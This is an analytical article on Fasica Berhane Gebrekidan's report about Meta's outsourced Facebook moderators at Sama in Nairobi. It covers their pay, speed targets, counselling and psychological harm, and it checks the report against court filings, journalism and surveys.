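# Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan's report on content moderation for Meta at Sama in Nairobi

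## Sama's Facebook moderation centre and the making of the report, 2019 to 2024

*Content moderation* (2024), by Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan, is a 40-page report on the people who reviewed Facebook posts for Meta at Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi, Kenya. Gebrekidan, an Ethiopian journalist, did the work herself for two years before Sama made her and her colleagues redundant in 2023. She then interviewed more than 15 of them about their working conditions and health. Her report appeared in the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that pays data workers to research and publish on their own workplaces. Data workers label, check or moderate data, including data that companies use to train AI systems. The project is backed by the DAIR Institute, an independent AI research body, and by the Weizenbaum Institute and TU Berlin, both in Germany.

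### From Meta to the moderator

A content moderator reviews posts on a platform and decides whether they break its rules. Social media companies first gave this job to their own staff, but as they gained users in hundreds of markets, they passed much of it to outsourcing firms (BPOs, for "business process outsourcing"). Coda Story (2023), a news outlet that interviewed moderators in Nairobi, put the number of moderators at such firms at about 100,000 worldwide. Meta says it has more than 15,000 reviewers at over 20 sites but does not say how many are its own employees.

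The ruling in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), by Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court, summarises Sama's account of how the moderators were hired. Sama said that Meta outsourced moderation to Sama's parent company, which subcontracted the work to the Kenyan company, which then hired the moderators. Sama therefore maintained that its Kenyan company had no direct legal relationship with Meta. Meta told the court that it had never employed the moderators.

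Meta was much more closely involved in the daily work. Moderators spent their shifts in its Single Review Tool (SRT), software that sends them tickets and records their speed and accuracy. A ticket is one post, image or video awaiting a decision. The average handling time (AHT) per ticket is used as a measure of a moderator's productivity. According to Gebrekidan, a team in Dublin sent policy changes to Sama's subject matter experts and quality analysts, who passed them on. Perrigo (2022) reported in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, an investigation for TIME magazine, that Facebook staff also flew in from Dublin every few months to give training. Sama told the court that its own managers, not Meta, tracked the moderators' work. Gebrekidan replied in an affidavit that those managers only took the figures from Meta's tool.

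### The Nairobi centre, 2019 to 2023

Facebook announced the centre on 7 February 2019 as its first in sub-Saharan Africa. It planned to have about 100 reviewers there by the end of the year, according to the announcement as published by Irish Tech News, *Facebook to Open Its First Content Review Centre in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2019). Gebrekidan gives a figure of more than 200 jobs, which is closer to the centre's later size, as Perrigo counted nearly 200 moderators in early 2022. Facebook's partner was then called Samasource. It became Sama in early 2021, as it changed from a non-profit into a business. It also labelled data for companies such as Google and Microsoft. Its executives often said that the way to help poor countries was to provide work rather than aid.

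Sama began moderating in March 2019. It advertised across Africa, directly and through agencies, for speakers of African languages who would move to Kenya. Two recruits told Perrigo that they had answered adverts for call centre agents. Mahlet Yilma Lemma, an Ethiopian moderator, swore the same in court and added that she learned what the job involved only in training. Sama answered that the offer letter gave the job title as content moderator, that trainers showed samples of the content, and that recruits could withdraw. Lemma agrees that her letter used that title but says she did not know what it meant.

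This grievance contributed to the first attempt to organise. Daniel Motaung, a South African graduate, had come to Nairobi to work as a Zulu-speaking moderator. In July 2019 he and his colleagues set up a WhatsApp group, which soon had more than 100 members, to discuss low pay, new compulsory night shifts and the trauma of the work. Motaung drafted a petition demanding that Sama double everyone's pay and threatening a strike if management did not engage within seven days. The group presented it on 30 July.

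Two executives flew in from San Francisco. Sama suspended Motaung, accused him of bullying colleagues into signing, and dismissed him two weeks later for gross misconduct. Motaung called the accusation ridiculous and said he had been preparing the papers to register a union. Three other participants told Perrigo that one of the executives made them choose between the petition and their jobs. Many people withdrew their names, and the strike never took place. Sama denies that there was any strike or labour action and says it dismissed three employees for violating workplace rules.

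Gebrekidan wrongly dates these events to 2020. Perrigo cites a termination letter dated 20 August 2019. Gebrekidan joined Sama in 2021, so she learned of the events from others. She may have confused them with the later dismissal of Jason White, a quality analyst from the same group, who says that Sama fired him in the summer of 2020. The wrong year matters little to her account of what happened, but she also writes that Sama fired Motaung without any warning, whereas Perrigo describes a suspension pending a disciplinary hearing.

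The story became public on 14 February 2022, when TIME published Perrigo's investigation. Perrigo had interviewed more than a dozen current and former Sama employees and read hundreds of pages of emails, payslips and contracts. He reported take-home pay as low as $1.50 an hour and a target of 50 seconds per ticket. He also described managers who refused wellness breaks, the short paid periods away from the screen that moderators were due on top of meals and counselling. Sama replied that it paid three times the Kenyan minimum wage. Meta said it audited its partners and required them to provide industry-leading pay and support. Two weeks after the investigation was published, Sama announced a pay rise, as Perrigo reported in *Facebook Content Moderators in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise* (2022). Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May, according to a TIME story that MediaWell excerpted.

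At a staff meeting on 10 January 2023, Sama announced that it would close its moderation operation, and 260 moderators faced redundancy. The company first set their last day for the end of February, then moved it to 31 March.

Gebrekidan and Sama disagree about who ended the contract. Gebrekidan writes that Meta terminated it without warning. Sama says it chose not to renew it so that it could concentrate on labelling images for computer vision, and it gave that reason in its notice to staff. But Gebrekidan told the court that Sama gave a different reason in its notice to the county labour office, the loss of its service contracts. Because the two reasons differ, her unqualified statement in the report is best read as one side's case. Majorel, a Luxembourg outsourcing firm, took over the work, and the moderators went to court over what they regard as retaliation.

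### A reporter on the moderation floor

Gebrekidan studied journalism at Mekelle University, in the capital of Ethiopia's Tigray region. She spent five years as a senior reporter at The Ethiopian Herald, an English-language daily, covering gender equality, disability, youth and social affairs. Sama recruited her in March 2021, four months into the war in Tigray, and put her in the Tigrinya and Amharic "market", its word for a team of moderators grouped by language or country.

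Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan is the fifth applicant in the 2023 case against Meta, Sama and Majorel in the Employment and Labour Relations Court, whose ruling quotes at length from her sworn account of the job. Her report describes the lawsuit but does not mention that she is one of the petitioners. Her author page states as fact that Sama laid her off for trying to form a union. Sama told the court that it had abolished every moderator's post, but that does not answer the petitioners' charge that the closure itself was the retaliation.

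Gebrekidan writes that she took on the research because, after the redundancy notice, nobody took responsibility for the psychological trauma she was going through. She also wanted to warn people who were considering the job and to press for new policy. Hearing and editing her colleagues' stories made her relive her own experience, but she also found the writing therapeutic.

### How the Inquiry works

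The Data Workers' Inquiry takes its name and basic idea from Karl Marx, who in 1880 put 100 questions to French workers about their conditions. Marx wanted what he called "exact and positive knowledge", and he hoped that answering would prepare workers for collective action. Milagros Miceli, the sociologist and computer scientist who leads the project, adopted this model because she was uneasy about her own research. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she recalls building a career on data workers' stories while their conditions stayed the same. She began planning the project in mid-2023. The Weizenbaum Institute's project page, *Data Workers' Inquiry*, lists 15 co-researchers and a duration of August 2023 to November 2024. By 2025 the project had engaged 25 workers and produced 21 works, including comics, podcasts and films.

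*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers recruit and pay data workers to conduct inquiries. They look for workers who already take part in organising at some level, partly because these workers have the knowledge and networks to handle the risks of speaking out. After exploratory interviews, the worker signs a contract, discusses those risks and becomes a "community researcher", who leads and signs an inquiry. The work takes 50 to 70 hours over two to three months and pays €35 an hour, or €1,750 to €2,450 in total. The organisers chose the rate to match the pay of an entry-level researcher at a German university.

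Group sessions then teach research methods and data management. The organisers pair each community researcher with an adviser from their own team, based on language, knowledge of the subject and existing trust. The researcher chooses the question, interviews or surveys co-workers, and manages a budget from which they can pay participants and helpers such as illustrators. Regular meetings deal with progress and gaps. The researcher then analyses the material and picks a format. Local lawyers check each piece before publication so that it does not expose the workers to legal liability. It appears under the worker's name, or anonymously if the worker prefers, with a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit.

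These details describe the project as a whole, which Miceli and colleagues illustrate with three inquiries other than Gebrekidan's. The documented facts about her report are limited to her authorship, the open licence, the funders, the names of five editors, including Miceli, and a short statement of method. The legal check presumably covered her report too, since Miceli says it covered every piece. There is no record of how many hours Gebrekidan worked, what she earned, who advised her or whether her interviewees were paid.

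### Fourteen voices

Gebrekidan drew on interviews, questionnaires and what she had seen on the job. More than 15 people took part, and she quotes 14 of them under pseudonyms, which they asked for out of concern for their safety. Of these 14, three are South African, three are Kenyan and two are Nigerian. Two come from Uganda or moderated in Luganda, and four worked on the Ethiopian market. Those whose ages she gives were between 26 and 33. All the participants were former moderators. She interviewed no counsellors or managers, and she includes no reply from Sama or Meta.

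This is a good design for describing how a workplace ran. People from different teams who recount the same shifts, rules on breaks and software can correct one another, and Gebrekidan knew enough to notice an odd answer. Sama confirmed part of her background when it accepted in court that she worked at its Nairobi office throughout her employment and did her moderation through the SRT. Interviews are also the right way to find out what the harm felt like, which payslips and policy documents could not show. They are weaker on matters that a moderator could not observe. An interviewee can report what a counsellor said in a session, but is poorly placed to know whether the counsellor held a licence or why management hired her.

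The study's design cannot show how common any experience was. Gebrekidan often writes of "most of the moderators", for instance saying that most had become addicted to drugs or other harmful habits after about a year. The sixteen interviewees would be about 6 percent of the 260 people who faced redundancy, and they were not a random sample. Many volunteered in the hope that their stories would help others, and unharmed colleagues had less reason to come forward. Gebrekidan does not print the questionnaire, tabulate the answers or state how many interviewees were suing the companies.

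The report also cannot establish whether the work caused the moderators' mental health problems. Gebrekidan interviewed people after the job had ended, and she presents no record of their earlier health and no comparison group. One interviewee, Arsema Araya, had fled the bombing of Mekelle and describes having symptoms of trauma before Sama hired her. An interview cannot separate the war's effect on her from the effect of the work. Gebrekidan concludes that her report shows a correlation between moderation and mental health, but that would require comparing people with more and less exposure, and everyone she quotes did the same job.

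### Workers' authority and its limits

The organisers would object that such tests miss the purpose. The Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* quotes Marx's view that workers "alone can describe with full knowledge the misfortunes from which they suffer". Miceli and colleagues contrast this with what they call parachute research, in which academics enter a community, collect data and leave. The argument matters in practice at Sama, where moderators signed non-disclosure agreements, could not bring phones onto the floor and worked in a separate building behind the main office. A former colleague could gain the trust of people whom an outside academic might never have found.

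But a worker's first-hand account cannot establish how common an experience is or what motivated the employer. The organisers acknowledge two further limits, the first of which is editing. They intervened in how the narratives were structured and how much they were copy-edited, and they accept that each intervention risked diluting the worker's voice. Miceli wrote that every suggested edit "felt like a small betrayal". No earlier draft of Gebrekidan's report is public, so readers cannot tell which of its general claims about technology companies were hers from the start.

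The other limit is the project's political commitment. Miceli and colleagues describe it as "politically committed to challenging the exploitation inherent in the AI industry", so exploitation is a premise of the Inquiry as well as something its researchers report. The recruitment rule has a similar effect, because it selects people who already had a dispute with their employer or at least a cause to advance. The organisers noticed the difficulty when one community researcher turned out to favour neoliberal economics. They asked themselves whether they had assumed too much about what workers think, but did not resolve the difficulty.

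Readers can allow for a declared commitment more easily than a hidden one, and it does not make a statement about break times or ticket targets false, but it does leave them more to check themselves. The lawyers were asked to review liability rather than accuracy, and five editors missed the wrong year for Motaung's dismissal, even though Gebrekidan links to the TIME article that gives the right one.

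## Targets, pay and wellness provision on the production floor

### Recruitment and training

Two of the moderators Gebrekidan interviewed thought they were taking call-centre jobs. Sokoro Thabiti, a Kenyan, had heard about the work from a friend, and an agency in Addis Ababa had recruited Anteneh Yegezu, an engineering graduate, in 2019. Their accounts match what other moderators told TIME and the court. But the email offering Gebrekidan a job in April 2021 called the position content moderator, according to the ruling in *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (Kenya Law, 2023). Sama may have become more open in the meantime. It told Perrigo that it had changed its induction since 2019 to be "more transparent about what to expect".

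Sama (2022) published a rebuttal of the TIME investigation, which Sama later updated, calling it "completely inaccurate" to suggest that it had hired people under false pretences. It said recruiters showed candidates sample content from the first interview. That conflicts with its statement in court that trainers showed the samples, because recruits like Mahlet Yilma Lemma had already moved to Nairobi by the time of training. The adverts and interview scripts from those years would show what candidates learned before they accepted.

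Training lasted three weeks. Most interviewees felt that Sama had tricked them, because the training material was much milder than what followed. Bonolo Melokuhle, a South African, calls it "just the tip of the iceberg". Her compatriot Annika Bandile says that the content also worsened gradually on the job, from mostly sexual material at first to the worst violence later. She sees this as a deliberate strategy, though a careful employer might also choose a gradual start. But *Facebook moderators narrate of horror tales behind Meta's walls* (Muthoni, 2023), an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, reports that Kiana Arendse, the first petitioner in the 2023 case, swore that her first ticket showed a killing. Gebrekidan told the court that the training was rushed and that trainers did not allow notes. Sama replied that nobody had complained at the time.

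### Nine hours on the floor

The four nine-hour shifts started at 7 am, 10 am, 7 pm and 10 pm. Ava Theodore, a Kenyan on the early shift, got up at five, travelled by public minibus and had to enter the SRT's "production" code at seven. If she logged in late, she made up the minutes after work, at the weekend or during her break.

She describes a noisy room where latecomers searched for a seat, cameras watched the desks and supervisors walked up and down behind them. During production time, moderators could not talk to colleagues, browse the internet or leave their chairs. Their only diversion was the SRT's group chat, where they exchanged memes. Other interviewees mention loud music from four speakers, and Gebrekidan adds that the steel roof made the room very hot. Ava also recalls that Sama stopped running a staff van in 2022. She was not sure whether this was retaliation for workers speaking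 out, but a photo caption in the report states it as fact.

Gebrekidan and Sama disagree about breaks. She writes that moderators had one hour a day for breakfast, lunch and the toilet, which left eight hours in the SRT. Sama told the court that they had an hour for lunch, two 15-minute tea breaks and unrestricted toilet breaks. In its rebuttal, Sama gives the same total of an hour and a half but describes it as time for meals and wellness, and adds that it capped the working week at 37.4 hours. Both accounts fit a week of five nine-hour shifts, which comes to 40 hours after a daily break of one hour and 37.5 after a break of an hour and a half.

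Moderators told TIME for its March 2022 story on the pay rise that the 37.4 hours covered only the time when Sama expected them to be logged in and looking at content. Meetings and wellness time brought the week to 40 hours, and an hour of breaks each day brought it to 45. If so, Gebrekidan's account of the breaks and Sama's figure for screen time are both correct. In 2019, however, managers had emailed staff telling them to work the full 45 hours without counting breaks, because of "client demand". The SRT's activity codes would show how long people actually spent on screen.

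### Fifty seconds, 90 percent and 100 dollars

Moderators who took longer than 50 seconds over a ticket pushed up their average handling time (AHT). They also had to keep their accuracy at 90 percent or above, or they lost a taxable quarterly bonus of $100. The bonus was worth about $33 a month before tax, nearly a tenth of the monthly pay of 40,000 Kenyan shillings that Gebrekidan reports.

Perrigo reports that Sama calculated the accuracy score by having a quality analyst, usually a former moderator, review some of the tickets again. If the two disagreed about whether to remove a post, or about which rule it broke, the analyst's view prevailed and the moderator's score fell. Perrigo gives the required score as 84 percent. This may have been the minimum for acceptable work and 90 percent the threshold for the bonus, or Sama may have changed the target. Employees told Perrigo that the time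 limit could range from 36 to 70 seconds, depending on workload and staffing. Team leaders checked moderators' speed weekly, reprimanded slow moderators and could move them off the Facebook contract into retraining.

The two targets conflicted, because moderators who looked more carefully took longer. The targets also discouraged moderators from protecting themselves. Sama listed several features that softened the images, including blurring and black and white. Bonolo says she had to unblur a ticket to decide on it, and one of Perrigo's sources avoided the features because they feared making a mistake and being marked down. Gebrekidan told the court that blurring took more time and led to wrong decisions, which were penalized.

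Moderators could meet the time limit on long videos only because they did not watch them through. Lemma and Arendse said that they had to watch the first and last 15 seconds. Under Facebook guidelines that Perrigo saw, moderators could stop after the first 15 seconds if the title, top comments and other signs looked innocent and nobody had flagged a later point. Meta said this was to avoid wasting time on long videos that did not appear to break its rules.

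At 50 seconds a ticket, the time limit implies 576 tickets in an eight-hour shift, or about 539 a shift on Sama's 37.4-hour week. Eight hours would yield 411 tickets at 70 seconds each and 800 at 36 seconds. These are rates of work rather than formal quotas, and they assume that tickets were always waiting.

Lemma gave a higher range of 500 to 1,000 items a day, as Muthoni reported. Five hundred items in eight hours allows 58 seconds each, which fits the 60-second limit she remembered from her training in 2019. A thousand leaves less than 29 seconds each, a faster pace than any target moderators have described. She may have had such days, as some posts take only a moment to judge, but they were probably not typical. Sama objected in court that 1,000 tickets at 60 seconds each would have meant a 16-hour day. This does not refute Lemma, because she had described 60 seconds as the maximum.

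Sama also denied pressing moderators to finish a ticket within 60 seconds. It said it did not consider speed or volume when it put people on a performance improvement plan or dismissed them for poor work. Even if that is true, Sama could still have measured speed and used it in other ways. Perrigo saw performance reviews that scored moderators against targets for both average handling time (AHT) and quality, which is good evidence that a speed target existed.

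It is less clear who set the target. One of Perrigo's sources said the pressure came from Sama's managers, who feared disappointing Facebook. Gebrekidan told the court that Meta prescribed the AHT. Meta said it asks contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they need.

Other moderators in Nairobi describe the same link between scores and pay. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a Tigrayan moderator whose employer is not named said that ambiguous posts about the Tigray war made it harder to stay fast and accurate, which affected his team's bonuses. The same target applied to every ticket, however difficult the decision.

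### What the moderators earned

Gebrekidan writes that basic pay was $1.50 an hour, or about 40,000 shillings a month after tax, and that Sama raised it to 60,000 after the TIME article. The two figures for the earlier pay do not match. Perrigo's conversions in early 2022 imply a rate of roughly 113.6 shillings to the dollar. At that rate, and with a 40-hour week (about 173 hours a month), 40,000 shillings a month was worth $2.03 an hour, and $1.50 an hour would have come to only about 29,500 shillings a month.

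Gebrekidan's job offer from Sama suggests an explanation. It included a basic salary of 40,000 shillings and an out-of-country allowance of 20,000, both before tax. Her report seems to combine this basic salary with TIME's hourly figure for take-home pay. That figure, more exactly $1.46, applied to Kenyan staff, who received no allowance. Foreign moderators took home about $2.20 an hour.

| Source | Pay described | Shillings a month | Dollars an hour |
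|---|---|---|---|
| Gebrekidan | Basic pay before the rise, given as after tax | 40,000 | 1.50 |
| Kenya Law | Gebrekidan's 2021 offer, before tax | 40,000 plus 20,000 allowance | Not given |
| Perrigo | Kenyan staff before the rise, after tax | Not given | 1.46 |
| Perrigo | Foreign staff before the rise, after tax | About 50,000 | 2.20 |
| TIME | Lowest-paid staff after the rise, after tax | About 50,000 | 2.20 |
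| Gebrekidan | Monthly salary after the rise | 60,000 | Not given |

The rise was 20,000 shillings a month for every moderator, so Gebrekidan's figure of 60,000 also fits basic pay before tax. Arendse's affidavit supports this reading. She gave her pay as 60,000 basic plus a 20,000 allowance, though she seems to be describing her original 2021 offer.

Business Today's *Complaint Accuses Meta of Underpaying Facebook Employees in Kenya* reports that the suit papers of 185 moderators also give a figure of $2.20 an hour and contrast it with $18 to $20 in other countries. This figure is compatible with the $1.50 in Gebrekidan's report, because it matches what foreign staff took home before the rise and what the lowest-paid took home after it. The gap with other countries is somewhat smaller than it looks if the foreign wages are before tax, as quoted wages usually are.

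Sama defends its pay as fair. In its rebuttal, it repeats the claim that it paid three times the minimum wage and adds that this was twice the living wage. In 2023 it told the Associated Press that its salaries were four times the minimum, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *'They should care about us'*. Perrigo cites a study by MIT researchers that put average pay at Sama, including benefits, at about 2.5 times the minimum. The moderators told Perrigo that their wages covered basic living costs but left nothing to save, which can be true even at three times the minimum wage if that minimum is low.

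Gebrekidan says Sama raised pay to ease media pressure. A human resources director told staff that the discussion would have happened anyway and that Sama had found the money by cutting other budgets. The timing makes Gebrekidan's explanation more likely but does not prove it.

Gebrekidan writes that Meta makes $2.5 billion in revenue every day, linking to an advertising website, but this figure is nearly seven times too high. Meta reported revenue of about $135 billion for 2023, or $370 million a day. Her argument that Meta could afford professional psychiatrists doesn't depend on the figure. At 60,000 shillings a month, basic pay for 260 moderators would have cost about $1.65 million a year, less than half a percent of Meta's actual revenue for one day.

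### Wellness breaks

Gebrekidan writes that moderators were entitled to a 20-minute wellness break twice a week but had to beg for it in the group chat. Perrigo heard the same complaint about begging, though he gives the entitlement as at least an hour a week. A former counsellor told him that managers had the final say on breaks and repeatedly refused them because of productivity. The counsellor's account is valuable support because it comes from someone who helped provide the service and had no ticket target.

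The report gives several accounts of what happened next. Ava says that Sama cut the breaks to one a week in retaliation for the TIME article. Gebrekidan herself writes that Sama either abolished wellness time or reduced it to 15 minutes once a week. Elsewhere she complains that team leaders refused the 20-minute break, saying that a particular market had already taken too many. She also says that most of the Tigrinya moderators could not get wellness time or annual leave during the war.

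The variation may be due to team leaders applying different rules, but she does not say which teams lost what, or when. Retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, because the former counsellor described refusals before TIME published anything. Sama says daily meal and wellness breaks were compulsory. Its rosters and the group chat messages would show how many requests managers granted before and after February 2022.

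Some interviewees thought the breaks were useless. Akello Kaikara, who moderated in Luganda, calls them a temporary solution to something that might affect a person for life.

### The counsellors

Sama also employed counsellors. Jandyose Mukasa, a Ugandan moderator, describes them as unlicensed and judgemental. She says they interrupted moderators who tried to describe what they had seen and suspected those who cried of trying to get leave. Gebrekidan adds that each shift had too few counsellors, so moderators who broke down on the floor had to queue to see one. She told the court that Sama deducted counselling time from the shift allocation, which would have given moderators another reason to avoid counselling.

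Sama, by contrast, says that moderators saw a qualified, licensed professional every two weeks, had group sessions at least twice a month and could ask for a private session at any hour. In 2023 it told the Associated Press that access to one-to-one counselling was unlimited and "without fear of repercussions". According to Muthoni, Arendse alleged that moderators had no counsellors at all, but Gebrekidan, a fellow petitioner, describes being sent to one after a violent video made her scream.

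Sama gave the court certificates showing that its counsellors were associate or accredited members of the Kenya Counselling and Psychological Association. Gebrekidan objected that nobody had authenticated the certificates and that the counsellors had no qualifications as psychiatrists. Both sides could be right about the qualifications, since an accredited counsellor need not be a psychiatrist or a psychologist. If the certificates are genuine, however, Jandyose's description of the counsellors as unlicensed is wrong, at least for those they cover. The association could confirm from its register whether the counsellors were members, but not whether they were suited to helping people whose job was to watch violent content.

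The claim that counsellors spied for management is harder to test. Perrigo also found that most of the moderators he spoke to distrusted the counsellors, and Gebrekidan told the court that group counselling offered no confidentiality. But her report gives no example of a counsellor passing on what a moderator had said in private. Distrust alone could have kept people away. Lwam Kidanemariam, another interviewee, did not talk to the counsellors because she was sure they would not keep what she said private.

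Moderators who wanted outside treatment had to rely on medical insurance. Sama told the court that the policy covered mental health care and paid up to 1 million shillings for inpatient care and 50,000 for outpatient care. Gebrekidan said that the policy did not cover mental health care and that 50,000 shillings, about $440 at the 2022 rate, was too little for psychiatric treatment. Business Today's summary of the suit papers gives 50,000 as the limit for inpatient and outpatient care combined.

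### Meta's requirements and the missing records

Meta told the Associated Press that its contracts require contractors to pay above the industry standard in their market and provide on-site support from trained practitioners. NTV Kenya's *'No job for humans'* reports a similar statement about one-to-one counselling, and RNZ (2024) reports one about counselling, training and fair pay. Meta gave The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) much the same reply about a later contractor in Ghana. These statements describe only what Meta asks of contractors. A contractor can pay above the local standard and still pay far less than Meta's moderators earn elsewhere.

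After the TIME investigation, a Meta employee suggested on an internal forum that the company publish any audits of the Nairobi centre. TIME asked to see them, but Meta did not acknowledge the request.

The companies hold most of the documents that could resolve these disputes. Gebrekidan told the court that Sama had locked the petitioners out of their email and the payslip system after they sued. Sama said staff could see their payslips and forward them to a private address. Payslips would settle the pay figures and the size of the bonus, and Meta's contract with Sama's parent company should show who set the targets. But establishing why wellness breaks were cut and how the counsellors behaved would probably require witnesses.

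In 2023 the employment court ordered the companies to provide proper medical and psychiatric care instead of wellness counselling. The Court of Appeal overturned the order a year later because the judge had decided contested facts before hearing evidence from both sides (Kenya Law, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others*, 2024). The trial would have to determine whether the moderators were ill and whether the work had caused their illness.

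## Psychological harm and moderating the Tigray war

### Lost sleep, drink and pills

Most of the moderators Gebrekidan quotes say the job did them lasting harm. She writes that for most, it began after a few months with lost sleep, night terrors and panic attacks. Images from tickets came back to them at home. Some withdrew from friends, lost interest in sex or became afraid to travel, and many drank or took pills to cope.

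Lethabo Lubanzi, a South African, chose to work nights from December 2020 to January 2023 to avoid the quarrels on the day shift. He calls this three years, though it is just over two. The night floor was quieter, but the hours left him with no social life. He found it hard to sleep after eight hours of violent material, knowing he would see more the next night, so he drank heavily after work and took drugs he does not name. He realised how addicted he was only when the job ended. By then he could not afford the things he had used to cope, and he still had panic attacks and could not sleep.

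The work damaged the intimate relationships of Chukwu Akinyemi, a Nigerian who joined Sama in 2019. He had grown up in the church and had seen little pornography. At Sama he watched it for more than three years, along with images of the dead. Watching pornography became a compulsion, and he lost interest in sex with a partner. When he dated, intrusive thoughts made him nervous and awkward, and the women eventually left. He now describes himself as addicted to masturbation, alcohol and drugs.

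Lwam Kidanemariam reviewed footage from Tigray and coped by trying to feel nothing. She had moved to Nairobi alone and found no friends she could trust at the office. She began taking prescribed and non-prescribed drugs. Antidepressants gave her a little relief in 2022.

Annika Bandile and Sokoro Thabiti both blame footage of crashes for their fear of the road. Sokoro has also been in three road accidents, the latest on his way to work in February 2023, so the footage may have worsened a fear he already had.

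These are the moderators' own descriptions. Gebrekidan writes that most of them were suffering from conditions such as untreated post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), insomnia, psychosis, anxiety and depression, but she does not say which of these a doctor had diagnosed. The term "drug dependency" in her title is also imprecise. Her list of the drugs moderators took includes alprazolam and codeine, which can cause dependence, but also citalopram and fluoxetine, which are standard antidepressants and would not indicate addiction if taken on a doctor's advice.

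She also reports that a South African moderator attempted suicide and that colleagues intervened. According to her, Sama took the worker to hospital, sent them back to South Africa soon afterwards and asked staff not to tell anyone outside the office.

Gebrekidan has many of the same symptoms. In *Mental Health In Content Moderation*, a blog post she wrote as Fasica Berhane for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, she describes panic attacks, daily grief and a habit of avoiding her memories. She says many former moderators have had a psychological evaluation and that most received prescriptions for antidepressants or anti-anxiety drugs, but that they could not afford psychotherapy.

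### The assessments filed in court

Stronger evidence reached the employment court in 2024. Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had assessed 144 of the 185 moderators who were suing Meta and Sama. RNZ reports that he classed 81 percent of them as having severe PTSD, which comes to about 117 people. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* puts the number at more than 140, apparently because it counts everyone he assessed.

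Kanyanya saw the moderators about a year after they had stopped the work. In an affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, he wrote that many were "still in a precarious emotional state". Many cried as they described what they had seen. *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content*, a news summary on Africa.com, says that some reported substance misuse, broken marriages and paranoia, but does not say how many. Sama did not respond to a request for comment.

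The assessments add a specialist's judgement to Gebrekidan's interviews and cover about nine times as many people. However, the 144 people assessed were volunteers, and those who felt worst may have been the most eager to take part. This cannot explain the whole result, because the share with severe PTSD among all 185 claimants would still be 63 percent even if none of the other 41 had it. But all 185 had chosen to sue and stood to gain from a diagnosis, and a psychiatrist must rely heavily on what patients say. Some of Gebrekidan's interviewees may also have been assessed, so the two sources may partly describe the same people.

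Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of the illness the content caused. By the time Kanyanya saw them, the moderators had also lost their jobs, many were far from home, and some had fled a war. Sama's image labellers would have made a useful comparison because they had the same employer and lived in the same city but did not moderate Facebook.

### Surveys of moderators

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 moderators from 12 African countries, including 49 who had worked on Meta's platforms. Gebrekidan and Miceli are co-authors. The survey used the CORE-10, ten questions about a person's psychological distress over the past week. A score of 20 or more indicates moderate-to-severe distress, and 25 or more severe distress.

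For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) gave the same test to 160 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry.

| Group | People | Average score | Scoring 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Meta moderators, Africa | 49 | 25.9 | 78 percent |
| Former TikTok moderators, Africa | 34 | 21.1 | 47 percent |
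| Current TikTok moderators, Africa | 44 | 17.2 | 32 percent |
| Moderators at one international company | 160 | 10.7 | Not given |

Abdelkadir and colleagues report the 47 percent as covering all their TikTok moderators, but their own counts show that it covers only the former moderators. The figure for all 78 was 38 percent.

The former Meta moderators' results are close to Kanyanya's, though the CORE-10 measures distress and cannot diagnose PTSD. The survey offers less support for Gebrekidan's statement that most moderators became addicted to drugs or other harmful habits. It found that 46 percent of the former Meta group used drugs or medication to cope, by their own account, but this figure does not separate addiction from treatment.

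Among the TikTok moderators, those who had left were more distressed than those still working. This fits the accounts of Lethabo and Anteneh Yegezu, who told Gebrekidan that they understood what the job had done to them only after it ended. But the survey did not follow anyone over time, and some people may have left because they were already unwell. Unemployment may also play a part. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as exposure and length of service, former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not. After the same adjustments, the difference between Meta and TikTok moderators was no longer significant.

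The researchers recruited through moderators' online groups, with help from members, and acknowledge that this may have skewed the sample. Spence and DeMarco's sample was better in this respect, because about 80 percent of their company's moderators answered. Almost a quarter of those who answered were in at least moderate distress.

Abdelkadir and colleagues conclude from the comparison that African moderators are worse off than those elsewhere, and blame working conditions and weak regulation. But exposure probably explains some of the gap, since about two-thirds of the African moderators saw distressing content several times a day, while only 29 percent of those at the international company saw it daily. In both surveys, people who were exposed more often were more distressed, as one would expect if the content does harm.

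By contrast, *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) found low levels of secondary traumatic stress, the kind that comes from contact with other people's trauma, at the outsourcing firm TaskUs. The study followed 311 people who reviewed highly graphic material, nearly all of them in Southeast Asia and India. Their average score hardly changed from their first three months to their second year. TaskUs had screened them before hiring and offered them resilience training during paid hours.

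TaskUs employs all the researchers, and the study had no control group that went without the training. Only 131 of the 311 participants completed the last stage, so the worst affected may have dropped out. Even so, the study is some evidence that moderators do not all become ill within about a year. Many of Gebrekidan's interviewees had done the job for longer than that, and some had moderated content from a war in their own country.

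### Watching Tigray from Nairobi

The war between Ethiopia's government and the leaders of its Tigray region began in November 2020 and ended in a peace agreement two years later. Eritrean troops and militia from the neighbouring Amhara region fought on the government's side. An estimated 600,000 to 800,000 people died, according to DAIR's *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content*. Tigray had no internet or electricity for most of the war, but journalists and activists still got footage out, and some of it reached the moderators in Nairobi as tickets.

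Gebrekidan writes that most of the Tigrinya moderators were refugees from the war. They reviewed videos of killings in their home region without knowing whether their families were alive. Gebrekidan did this for months while wondering about her own parents. Rahel Gebrekirkos, one of the first Tigrinya recruits, calls the work "the darkest two years of my life" but says she could not leave because she had no other income.

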